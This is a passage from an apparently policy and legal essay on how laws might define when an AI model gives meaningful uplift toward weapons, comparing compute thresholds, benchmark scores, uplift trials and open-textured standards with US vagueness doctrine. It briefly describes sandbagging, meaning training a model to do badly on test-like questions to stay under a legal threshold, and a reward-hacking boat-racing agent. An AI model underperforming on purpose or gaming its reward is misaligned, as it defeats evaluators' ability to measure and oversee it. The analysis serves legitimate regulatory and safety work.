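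The thresholds also cover more models every year. Sexton (2026) cites estimates in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025, while only a handful had passed 10^26. The projections for 2030 are 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. If the unit had to examine hundreds of models, it could give little time to the few that might help somebody build a weapon.

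### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a legal rule "misspecified" when it relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI safety research, where "specification" means telling a system what one wants from it. OpenAI researchers once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The agent scored more by circling in one spot and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly. Similarly, a law is misspecified when people can satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, or when it burdens people who have nothing to do with that purpose.

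American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. They raised it three more times in 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could restrict access to that much computing power, but the government kept the metric until 2006.

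Throughout those years an exporter could look up the limit and know exactly what the rule allowed, so the rule gave excellent notice, but it did little for national security. A 1992 law on home music recording failed more completely. Congress defined "digital musical recording" so precisely that the term excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device, although it recognised that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Precise wording can protect a law from a vagueness challenge without making the law effective.

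*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that a compute threshold will soon become both overinclusive and underinclusive. As compute gets cheaper, more harmless models exceed it, and as training gets more efficient, more dangerous ones stay below it. The figures above suggest that both are happening.

Proposed corrections would move the threshold in opposite directions. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulators must lower it if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Lowering the threshold as training improves keeps it tied to a fixed level of danger, while raising it as the industry advances limits it to the newest and least understood models.

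Misuse uplift depends mostly on a model's absolute capability. A model that can teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus does not become safer when a better model overtakes it, although Erben and colleagues note that society may build defences in the meantime. A rising threshold would exempt later models like it from scrutiny just as more companies became able to build them. Compute is therefore a poor long-term test of uplift. It is better for finding new dangers early because, as Arnold and Bernardo observe, a model with more training still tends to outperform one with less when both get the same amount of inference.

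Researchers have also proposed considering how many people use a model, in a study for the Commission's science service described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This measure may suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as the spread of false information. It is much less useful for weapons, where one capable user may be enough to cause harm.

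### Scores on a named test

A legislature could skip the first proxy and regulate capability directly. The law would name a set of questions, specify how evaluators put them to the model and set a threshold score. For example, it might require extra safeguards for any model that correctly diagnoses at least 60% of a set of failed virology experiments. The developer or a government evaluator could run the test on the finished model, so the developer would learn the result after paying for the training but before release.

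Whether a developer could check its own position depends on whether the government publishes the test questions. If it does, every developer can run the test, but the questions and answers will end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. If the government keeps them secret, the score is more meaningful, but the developer has to wait for the regulator to announce it. A public practice set would help developers estimate where they stand, at least for models that are not close to 60%.

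A low score is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Erben and colleagues explain that results change with the phrasing of the questions and the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows, and that a model may fail a task it could do with better prompting. An attacker with months to work may find a prompt the evaluator missed. The version a company submits may also differ from the one it sells.

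Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser (2026) describes development pipelines organised around standardised tests, and argues that metrics degrade when people optimise for them. The usual response is to introduce a harder test, but Gasser thinks this treats each failure as a local technical problem when the cause is the system that rewards high scores. Erben and colleagues, for example, mention SuperGLUE among the general benchmarks that are candidates for a threshold. Researchers introduced it in 2019 as a harder successor to an earlier test, and models had passed its human baseline by 2021. A legal threshold set at that baseline would now cover almost every serious language model.

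Today companies mostly want high scores, because high scores sell models. A law that imposed duties at 60% would give them a reason to score 59%. A developer could do this honestly by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, which is what the legislature would want. It could also train the model to do badly on questions that resemble the test, which is known as sandbagging. Nobody could tell from the score alone which of the two the developer had done.

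Erben and colleagues suggest using a varied basket of benchmarks with standard prompts, which would make sandbagging harder. But Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one, and the basket would not remove that incentive. Compute has an advantage here because developers have to plan and pay for it whether or not a law makes them count it.

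### A number for uplift itself

The most direct numeric rule would set a threshold for uplift itself. A law could require extra safeguards for any model that helps novices complete a named laboratory task at least twice as often as novices who have only a search engine. An independent laboratory could measure this with a randomised trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. The developer could not know whether its model met the threshold until the trial ended, by which time it might have a newer model ready.

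Fixed numeric rules are hard to write partly because thresholds of "twice as much" and "ten points more" can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models.

| Test users | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Gain in points | "Doubles success" | "Adds ten points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 4% | 9% | 2.25 | 5 | Caught | Not caught |
| People with some training | 40% | 55% | 1.4 | 15 | Not caught | Caught |

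A legislature that measures uplift as a ratio is choosing to focus on novices, who nearly always fail without help, while one that measures it in percentage points is choosing to focus on people who are already fairly competent. Which of the two models is more dangerous depends on who is likely to try. If 1,000 novices and 100 trained people made an attempt, the model that helps novices would produce 50 extra successes and the model that helps trained people would produce 15. If there were 1,000 of each, the figures would be 50 and 150. The legal threshold would therefore depend on a guess about the population of attackers, which a phrase like "doubles success" does not reveal.

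Each rule also misses some large increases in success. A doubling rule can never cover a model if more than half of the test users succeed without it, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A ten-point rule doesn't cover a model that raises the chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, although that is a hundredfold increase. A law could regulate any model that meets either test, but it would then cover one that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

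Trial results are also subject to chance. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 9%. The total, about 760, is roughly five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A trial of that size could show that the model helped, but showing that it at least doubled the success rate would take far more people. The rule must therefore specify whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the best estimate fell short of a doubling, but the range of uncertainty included one. The models in that trial would pass a rule that uses the best estimate but fail one that requires the developer to rule out a doubling.

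Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) describes the "80 percent rule", a ratio American employers have long used. Under this rule, many companies aim to hire people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the majority group. The ratio can serve as a rough warning that prompts an employer to examine its hiring. But according to the brief, it may come to resemble a quota when an algorithm enforces it strictly, because the company starts hiring to satisfy the ratio.

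A developer could also manipulate an uplift ratio. Under a doubling rule, it would have reason to recruit volunteers who are good at laboratory work, because a higher starting rate is harder to double. To prevent that, the law would have to define "novice", and it would also have to specify the task and the search tools available to the comparison group. The ratio would set only how large an increase counts, which is one of the five questions that "meaningful uplift" leaves open. The law would still have to answer the other four, in words or with more numbers.

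### How defenders of numbers reply

Few defenders of numeric rules expect one figure to last. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and recommend reviews at predictable intervals, with a clause that limits how far a regulator may stretch the law. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year. Because training runs typically take two to six months, they also propose that regulators publish a forecast of future thresholds, so that a change does not surprise a developer in the middle of a run.

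The European record on updating its threshold is discouraging so far. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing the Commission to raise the figure, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi described the figure as a product of 2023 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The delay has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of global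 turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

American agencies also face legal obstacles. They normally have to publish a proposed change and answer public comments, which can take from several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* advises Congress to explicitly grant any power to update a definition. Agencies can still sometimes move fast. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the export limits of October 2022, the Commerce Department announced new limits a year later and brought them into force in less than a week.

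Quick changes to a numeric threshold reduce the certainty that made it attractive, since developers may not know what it will be next year. But they can still look up today's threshold, which no one can do for how much uplift is "meaningful."

A legislature can also make a numeric threshold flexible. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test would have covered dangerous but efficient models below the threshold, but it would have led to disputes about which models perform equally well. The final version dropped this test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded large models once compute became cheap and so helped avoid burdening harmless ones.

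Rebuttable presumptions involve a similar trade-off. Under the EU's scheme, a developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does. Sara Hooker calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Erben and colleagues answer her by citing the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. If the Commission can reach small dangerous models individually, it need not lower the threshold for everyone. But then the developer of a small model can't be sure that staying below the threshold exempts it, and both sides have to argue about capability and risk in qualitative terms.

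The most persuasive reply is to use the number for a more limited purpose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools that serve different functions and cannot replace one another. Arnold and Bernardo would use compute as a first filter and then evaluate the capabilities of the models it catches. Catching a harmless model does limited damage, since the model is assessed, not banned. The filter remains dangerous if it is too narrow, because nobody has to examine the models it misses.

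California already uses its compute figure as a filter. This makes the boundary of the law clear, but it doesn't answer the objection that "material" and "expert-level assistance" are vague.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which developers are covered by their spending rather than by their models. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company can find its previous year's spending in its accounts, and that figure does not depend on how it trains its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of frontier companies and their spending to change much more slowly than the technology.

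Some writers compare AI companies with banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise many financial firms as a whole, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI company might have one powerful model that lacks sensitive biological data and a weaker model that has it. Both might fall below the threshold for dangerous models, but a person with access to both could combine them. A regulator that supervised the whole company would be more likely to notice this risk.

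A spending threshold could also miss a small company that cheaply trains a published open-weight model on dangerous material and releases the result. This gap widens each year as training costs fall. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. California uses both kinds, one for compute and one for revenue.

The sample statute still relies on qualitative language despite its billion-dollar figure, which counts only spending on models meant to show adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This will rarely matter for the largest companies, which spend far more than $1 billion on work that plainly qualifies. They could tell from the statute that they are covered, but not how much help to a would-be attacker is too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what a covered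 company would have to do.

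## The case for open-textured standards applied case by case

A legislature can have good reasons for not fixing in advance how much help with misuse is too much. It may know too little about future models to choose a sensible number, while a developer or a court will have a real model to examine. Drivers obey laws against careless driving even though those laws set no numerical threshold for carelessness. Legal philosophers and economists developed this defence of vague standards long before anyone applied it to AI.

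### Open texture and a chicken coop

In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, Lawrence Burr had put his chicken coop on iron wheels and towed it along a road with a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels could damage whether or not the coop carried anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the law before that ruling may not have settled whether the coop was a vehicle.

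The word "vehicle" has what the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. A lorry is clearly a vehicle and a hat clearly is not, but someone has to decide the unclear cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained that law has to use general words because no government could give each person separate instructions. General words work because people can usually recognise what they cover. But legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language*, explains that Hart thought open texture an advantage because it allows reasonable interpretation when a new kind of problem arises.

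A legislature might regulate chatbots by the accuracy of their answers to questions about viruses. That rule would not cover a later system that answered no questions but planned the experiments and ordered the supplies itself, much as the 1992 law on home recording did not cover the MP3 player. A court applying a qualitative standard could still find that the system would "materially contribute" to an attack.

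"Meaningful uplift" has clear cases. A spelling checker gives a would-be poisoner none, and a model that guides anyone through every step of making a nerve agent gives a great deal. The difficulty is that many cases fall between these two. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, defends the view that no legal system can eliminate vagueness and argues, more tentatively, that the unclear cases are not trivial or marginal. A defender of uplift standards therefore cannot promise that hard cases will be rare.

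### How a vague word can guide conduct

Lawmakers usually set a number or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, use an evaluative word such as "careless". They seldom rely on vague descriptions such as "bald" tyres or "driving very fast". A tyre loses its tread one molecule at a time, and nobody can identify the molecule whose loss makes it bald. A driver who has to take care can consider the rain, the load in the back and the children on the pavement, while one who knows only that bald tyres are illegal can do little except wonder how much wear is too much.

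Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) develops this point from a 1917 Ohio case about a law against driving at an unreasonable speed. Waldron argues that such a law does guide drivers, because it directs them to work out what speed suits the conditions. He thinks this approach respects people's intelligence as much as a speed limit does, though in a different way.

Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, goes further and treats some vagueness as a benefit. Her example is the Shared Space movement in European road design, whose founder, Hans Monderman, believed that signs and signals make drivers less considerate. Villages that removed their signs, road markings and speed humps saw lower speeds and less severe accidents, apparently because drivers had to watch each other. A developer that has to consider whether its model is dangerous may likewise notice things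 it would ignore if the model only had to score below 60% on a test. But drivers who misjudge a village street may be hurt themselves, whereas the victims of a misused model will mostly be strangers to the company that released it.

By itself, "meaningful uplift" is closer to "bald" than to "careless", since it gives a developer little to consider except how much uplift counts as meaningful. California's wording is better in this respect because it links the help to a disaster, so the developer can consider whether its model would make such a disaster appreciably more likely.

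That purpose settles part of the dispute over Hong and colleagues' trial. If the law exists to prevent attacks, getting further through a procedure matters to the extent that it predicts someone with more time would finish, so a company could not dismiss it merely because few volunteers finished in eight weeks. The purpose helps less with choosing a baseline. An official who wants to prevent deaths has a reason to compare a new model with older public ones, since an attacker could use those instead, but also a reason not to, since ten small improvements can add up to a large one.

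These writers also make substantial concessions. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, accepts that evaluative terms work worst where there is good reason to doubt that the people bound by them and the officials enforcing them will apply them alike. Drivers, police officers and judges all use the roads and have similar ideas about careless driving. The concession applies with particular force to uplift standards, because very few judges have watched a novice try to grow a virus and even specialists have no agreed threshold for meaningful uplift.

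Shiffrin's defence assumes that people, or at least their advisers, know the standard and try to follow it. She also accepts that a sudden switch to standards might work badly for people who are used to rules.

The hardest concession is that, if the law did not settle whether a chicken coop was a vehicle, Burr was guilty of something that was not clearly an offence when he did it. Hart accepted that judges make a choice in such cases. He suggested that when industries must charge a "fair rate" or maintain a "safe system" of work, it may be best to withhold penalties until a regulator has specified what those words require. An AI statute would then keep its broad words, but no one would be fined for misjudging "material" until an agency had explained the term.

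### Kaplow's arithmetic

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when to work out what the law requires. With a rule, the government does most of that work before anyone acts. A standard leaves some of it to each person who has to comply and each court that later judges them. Rules therefore usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

Suppose a rule about uplift costs $10 million to write, because the government has to run trials and consult experts, and $0.1 million to apply each time. A standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply. In millions of dollars:

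cost of the rule = 10 + 0.1 × number of decisions

cost of the standard = 1 + 1 × number of decisions

A standard is cheaper than a rule for a question that comes up rarely. After three decisions, the rule has cost $10.3 million and the standard $4 million. After ten, each has cost $11 million, and after 100, the rule has cost $20 million and the standard $101 million.

Kaplow includes the cost to people who are deciding how to act, so a developer's own judgment before a release counts as a decision here. Ten decisions could accumulate within a year or two even if nobody went to court.

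The calculation changes if the government has to rewrite the rule for every generation of models. Suppose each rewrite costs another $10 million, while the standard's wording stays the same.

| Model generations | Decisions per generation | Cost of the rule ($ million) | Cost of the standard ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 52 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 55 | 51 |
| 5 | 40 | 70 | 201 |

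Rewriting the rule saves $0.9 million per decision, so it pays for itself only if at least twelve decisions follow before the next rewrite. More frequent releases favour the rule if the same text can cover all of them, but favour the standard if each major release makes the rule obsolete. How many releases a rule can cover depends on what it measures. A threshold for helping novices with one laboratory task might last several years, while a score on a named benchmark might not last a year.

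Past decisions can also make a standard cheaper to apply. If five published decisions settled enough questions to halve the cost of each later one, the rule would not be cheaper overall until the seventeenth decision.

The figures so far leave out the cost of mistakes. If a rule overlooks a dangerous model and adds a 1% chance of a billion-dollar disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, as much as the rule cost to write. But standards lead to mistakes as well. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. This matters less for the largest developers, which have lawyers and testing teams, than for a small company that adapts an open-weight model.

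Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, and repeats the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be elaborate, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Some of the failures of compute thresholds come from using a single figure for everything. A longer rule, with separate limits for different users, tasks and kinds of release, would avoid some of them, but it would take more work to write and update, and it might not be easy to follow. Shiffrin mentions the complaint that tax rules have become too voluminous to apply simply.

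### Half a century of "unreasonable risk"

American law already uses undefined degrees of risk as standards. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, a phrase Congress did not define. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The judges used the phrase without difficulty. They held that the agency had not justified a ban over milder measures, as the Act then required, and they objected to spending $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives.

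That decision gave "unreasonable" some content by indicating roughly what price per life was too high. But it also made the power much harder to use, and the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the same section until 2019. By then Congress had amended the Act. The 2016 amendments kept the term "unreasonable risk" without defining it, but barred the agency from considering cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. In 2024 the EPA banned the only form of asbestos still in commercial use.

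The EPA has gradually come to use numbers in applying the standard. Its assessments commonly compare a worker's extra lifetime cancer risk with a benchmark of one in 10,000, which guides the decision without settling it. Other parts of the standard have changed between administrations. Officials in the first Trump administration judged the risk of each use of a chemical separately, while officials under President Biden judged the chemical as a whole. Companies have been subject to the standard for decades, but its meaning has not steadily become clearer.

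Consumer product law is a closer parallel to frontier AI because the company has to make the judgment itself. A manufacturer must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns that a product may create an "unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". The Commission's regulations list factors to consider without giving them fixed weights, including the product's usefulness, how many consumers are exposed, how severe and likely the injury is, and whether safer alternatives exist. The Commission advises companies that are unsure to report, which is sensible when the duty is only to send a notice but would be much more expensive to follow if the duty were to withhold a product.

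Courts have turned some standards into near-rules. American law long required only that punitive damages, extra sums meant to punish a defendant, not be "excessive". As Shiffrin recounts, the U.S. Supreme Court has since indicated that they should not typically exceed four times the victim's actual damages, or nine times except in unusual cases. Shiffrin criticises the reasoning behind the change, but it shows that courts can attach numerical limits to a vague word without a new statute.

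Industry practice can also help define what a qualitative standard requires. In a copyright case about the copies of web pages that Google stored, the court gave weight to the company's use of robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what search engines should leave alone. Following robots.txt was standard in the industry, and it helped Google win. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, propose a similar approach to copyright in AI training, in which a court would consider whether a developer's training decisions "substantially" affected how much text its model memorised. They tested the idea on Pythia, an open-source model whose training data included extra copies of some sources, and used statistical comparisons to estimate the effect of including those copies. They expect the standard to become more like a rule as it incorporates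 outside technical guidelines, but they do not want the measurements to replace a judge's decision.

Uplift standards could develop in the same way. A court might hold that the proper baseline is a novice with a search engine, which would settle one ambiguity in "meaningful uplift" for later cases. An agency could publish examples of gains it considers serious, and developers could agree on a common laboratory task. After several years, these steps might produce a fairly precise test based on experience with actual models.

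### What an adjudicator would weigh

Suppose a model with every safeguard removed raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 2% to 10%. One company offers the model only through its own website, with filters that stop 19 out of 20 people who try to misuse it. If the people they stop gain nothing, the average gain is 0.4 percentage points. Another company publishes the same model's parameters, so anyone can download it and remove the filters. The gain for anyone who does is eight percentage points. The underlying model would receive the same score in both cases.

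The smaller figure isn't fixed either. If someone posts a reliable way around the filters, the gain rises towards eight points until the company repairs them. The company can watch for suspicious use, close accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight release.

An adjudicator would want to know who could use the model, whether the company checked their identities, how well the safeguards had resisted determined testers, and how quickly the company could respond to a failure. They would also look at the results of trials with novices and specialists, and at how closely the test tasks resembled a real attack. They would have to consider which rival models an attacker could already use, and whether the attacker was likely to know about them.

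A formula that combined these facts would still require someone to make judgments for each release. A legislature could, for example, multiply the capability gain by the share of attackers who get past the filters. But that share would come from testing, and testers may be more or less persistent than real attackers. The formula would also need a rule for models that are nearly as good, hard to find or likely to disappear. Putting all these judgments into a single number could make them look more exact than they are.

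The statute can still leave an adjudicator less to weigh, as California's exclusion for public information does by disregarding other foundation models.

### Who pays for the clarity

Every other owner of a wheeled chicken coop could learn from Burr's conviction what the law required, but Burr had to be convicted first. The first AI company to lose a case about "material" risk would be in the same position. How unfair this is depends on the penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a "large" frontier developer's annual revenue. The daily fines in the July FRONTIER bill could have cost a company far more. Holding back penalties, as Hart suggested, would largely remove the unfairness, but an agency would then have to explain what the law requires, and Congress or the state would have to fund that work.

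A more serious difficulty is that there may be very few cases. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, and catastrophes are rare. Companies also settle. Manufacturers charged with failing to report dangerous products usually agree to a penalty while denying the Commission's charges, so decades of enforcement have produced few court rulings on where an unreasonable risk begins. The cases that reach a judge may be easy ones. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had delayed reporting juicers that burst apart in customers' kitchens, but that ruling gives little guidance to a manufacturer whose product has a less obvious defect.

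California's arrangement makes this worse, because many disputes will be about the wording of a company's own framework. A ruling on what one developer meant by "significantly help" may have little bearing on another's "meaningful counterfactual assistance". A law that required approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, could produce a decision for every major model, so the meaning could develop much faster.

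Those decisions would be useful to other developers only if they could read them. An agency that examines help with biological weapons cannot publish the prompts that worked or the steps at which the model corrected a mistake. Developers will also want to protect commercial secrets. If everything stays confidential, later applicants learn nothing from earlier decisions, and in Kaplow's terms the standard never gets cheaper to apply. The agency could safely publish much of its reasoning, including the type of user, the baseline, the approximate size of the gain and the safeguards that persuaded it. It would need to give enough detail for another company to compare its own model.

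Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. An agency could approve one company's model for having "adequate" safeguards and refuse a rival's for lacking them, and no outsider could tell whether the two models differed. Dickinson (2026) warns in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies tend to capture their regulators and that officials enforce laws selectively. A developer also knows better than any official what an extra safeguard would cost, so under a flexible standard it has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

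Dickinson's remedy is to rely on courts and on general laws about harm and fraud, which apply to everyone and develop slowly through decisions. That supports case-by-case reasoning but not necessarily an uplift statute, since Dickinson is sceptical of laws written for a particular technology. The same companies can also lobby over where a fixed rule sets its number, but once the legislature has published that number, outsiders can see whether the regulator applies it equally. Under a standard, outsiders need published reasons to check this, and a refused company needs a court that can compare its treatment with that of its rivals. Dickinson also notes that agencies burdened by slow rulemaking turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement. These quickly give a vague word some content, but they leave the public and the courts with less control over its meaning.

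## How strictly US courts would test an uplift standard

US courts require more clarity from laws that impose prison sentences or restrict speech than from laws that only fine businesses. Legislators could put an uplift standard in any of these kinds of law, so the same wording might survive a vagueness challenge in one statute and fail in another.

### The sliding scale

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Flipside, a shop in an Illinois village, sold records and jewellery, as well as water pipes, rolling papers and a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it. In 1978 the village began to require a $150 licence for selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Selling without one carried a fine of $10 to $500 for each day. The owner asked the village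 attorney which items the law covered, and the attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop. He did so, but the shop then sued instead of applying for a licence.

Every justice who took part voted for the village. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion set out what makes courts more or less demanding. They tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses have to plan carefully, have reason to read the law before they act, and may be able to ask an official what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, because a wrong guess has less serious consequences than it would under a criminal law. A scienter requirement, which makes liability depend on what the defendant knew or intended, also helps because the law is then less likely to surprise the people it punishes. But a law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right has to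 be clearer, and Marshall thought this was perhaps the most important factor.

The drug ordinance's fines were nominally civil, but few shops wanted to register as sellers of drug equipment, and the village conceded that the law was "quasi-criminal". Marshall decided that it was clear enough even for a criminal law. The village's guidelines listed "roach clips", which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, and the police chief had never seen anyone use one for anything else. The phrase "marketed for use" was clearer still, since a shop can hardly market a pipe for smoking cannabis without meaning to. The Flipside had displayed its pipes near a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine*.

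California's SB 53 regulates businesses and punishes them with fines. Both facts favour the state in a vagueness challenge. But a developer can breach its own framework without intending to, and no California agency is responsible for explaining what "expert-level assistance" means. In Hoffman Estates, by contrast, a shopkeeper who was unsure what the ordinance covered could ask the village for an interpretive rule.

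Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises the Court's approach as "a series of blunt categorizations". For example, the July FRONTIER bill's fines of up to $10 million a day count as civil penalties, though most companies would fear them more than a minor criminal conviction. A judge could treat such fines as close to criminal, as Marshall did with much smaller ones, but the categories would not require it.

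### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

A facial challenge attacks a law as written, and if it succeeds, nobody has to obey the law. An as-applied challenge attacks only the state's use of the law against the challenger. *Hoffman Estates* made facial challenges hard to win by requiring the challenger to show that the law is vague in all of its applications, unless the law reaches constitutionally protected conduct. A model that guides any stranger through making a nerve agent gives "expert-level assistance" on any sensible reading, so California's phrase has at least one clear application.

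*Johnson* weakened this rule, because Scalia refused to save the residual clause merely because some crimes plainly fell within it. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), however, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit treated *Johnson* as an exception. It held that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers ordinarily cannot challenge that law as vague on its face. The plaintiffs were on the government's No Fly List, and the criteria for the list required officials to predict whether someone posed a terrorist threat. The court found the criteria clear enough as applied to them. The ruling helps defenders of uplift standards, since it suggests that a law is not vague simply because applying it requires a prediction.

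Most developers would therefore do better with an as-applied challenge, but they would have to show that their own models fall in the unclear middle. A developer would have to give a court its test results and argue that they leave open whether its model would help somebody build a weapon, which few companies would want to do in public.

### Guessing at a matter of degree

The Supreme Court has long accepted that a criminal law may require people to judge a matter of degree, even when a wrong judgment is a crime. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), dealers in turpentine and rosin appealed their convictions under the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law. Two years earlier the Court had read the Act as forbidding only "undue" restraints of trade, and the dealers argued that nobody could tell beforehand when a restraint became undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law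 is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. For example, someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act was by common experience. The Court overturned the convictions over errors in the jury instructions, but it upheld the Act.

In *Johnson*, Scalia quoted Holmes's opinion in *Nash* to explain why ordinary "substantial risk" laws are valid, so *Nash* is good authority for words such as "material". Its appeal to common experience is less helpful here. Jurors know roughly how dangerous it is to fire a gun into a crowd, but they have no comparable sense of how much a chatbot's advice on cell culture adds to the risk of an epidemic.

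In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a truck carrying carbon bisulphide, a highly flammable liquid, had exploded in the Holland Tunnel between New Jersey and New York and injured about 60 people. A federal regulation required drivers with such loads to avoid tunnels and crowded places "so far as practicable". The trucking company argued that this was too vague for a criminal charge. Six justices disagreed, partly because the statute punished only knowing violations. Prosecutors would have to prove that a safer practicable route existed, and that the company knew of it or had deliberately failed to look for one. The majority saw nothing unfair in making a company that comes very close to breaking a rule bear the risk of breaking it. The three dissenters wanted more precision from an agency writing criminal rules.

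The regulation in *Boyce* required companies to compare routes, which they can do with a map. An uplift standard requires no such comparison, because it concerns how dangerous a model is, not whether the developer had a safer way to release it. A legislature could add one, for example by punishing a developer that published a model's parameters knowing that offering the model through its own website, with filters, would have served the same customers at much lower risk. Whether the safer alternative was "practicable" would still be a matter of degree, but the developer would at least have two known options to compare.

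A mental element can also save a vaguely worded law if it concerns something clearer than the vague word. The ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices that Scalia discussed in *Johnson* had no such element, and the Court struck it down in 1921. In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963), the Court upheld a criminal ban on "unreasonably low" prices, as applied to a company accused of selling milk below cost, because the statute required a purpose of destroying competition. A company knows whether it is trying to destroy competition, even if it cannot say exactly when a price becomes unreasonable.

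Adding "knowingly" to an uplift standard would reduce its vagueness much less, because a developer can know every result of its tests and still not know whether the gain is "meaningful". Requiring an intent to help attackers would remove nearly all the uncertainty, but it would also exempt nearly every developer, since companies that release dangerous models are usually careless or optimistic and don't intend to help attackers. A middle course would be to punish a developer that knew its own staff had judged a model to be over the threshold and released it without the promised safeguards.

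### "Expert advice or assistance"

The federal ban on supporting terrorism contains the phrase closest to California's "expert-level assistance". The ban makes it a crime to give "material support", including "training", "service" and "expert advice or assistance", to any foreign organisation on a government list. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach two listed groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil, to pursue their aims peacefully through international law and petitions to the United Nations. They risked up to 15 years in prison, and argued that the terms were too vague for them to know whether the teaching was legal.

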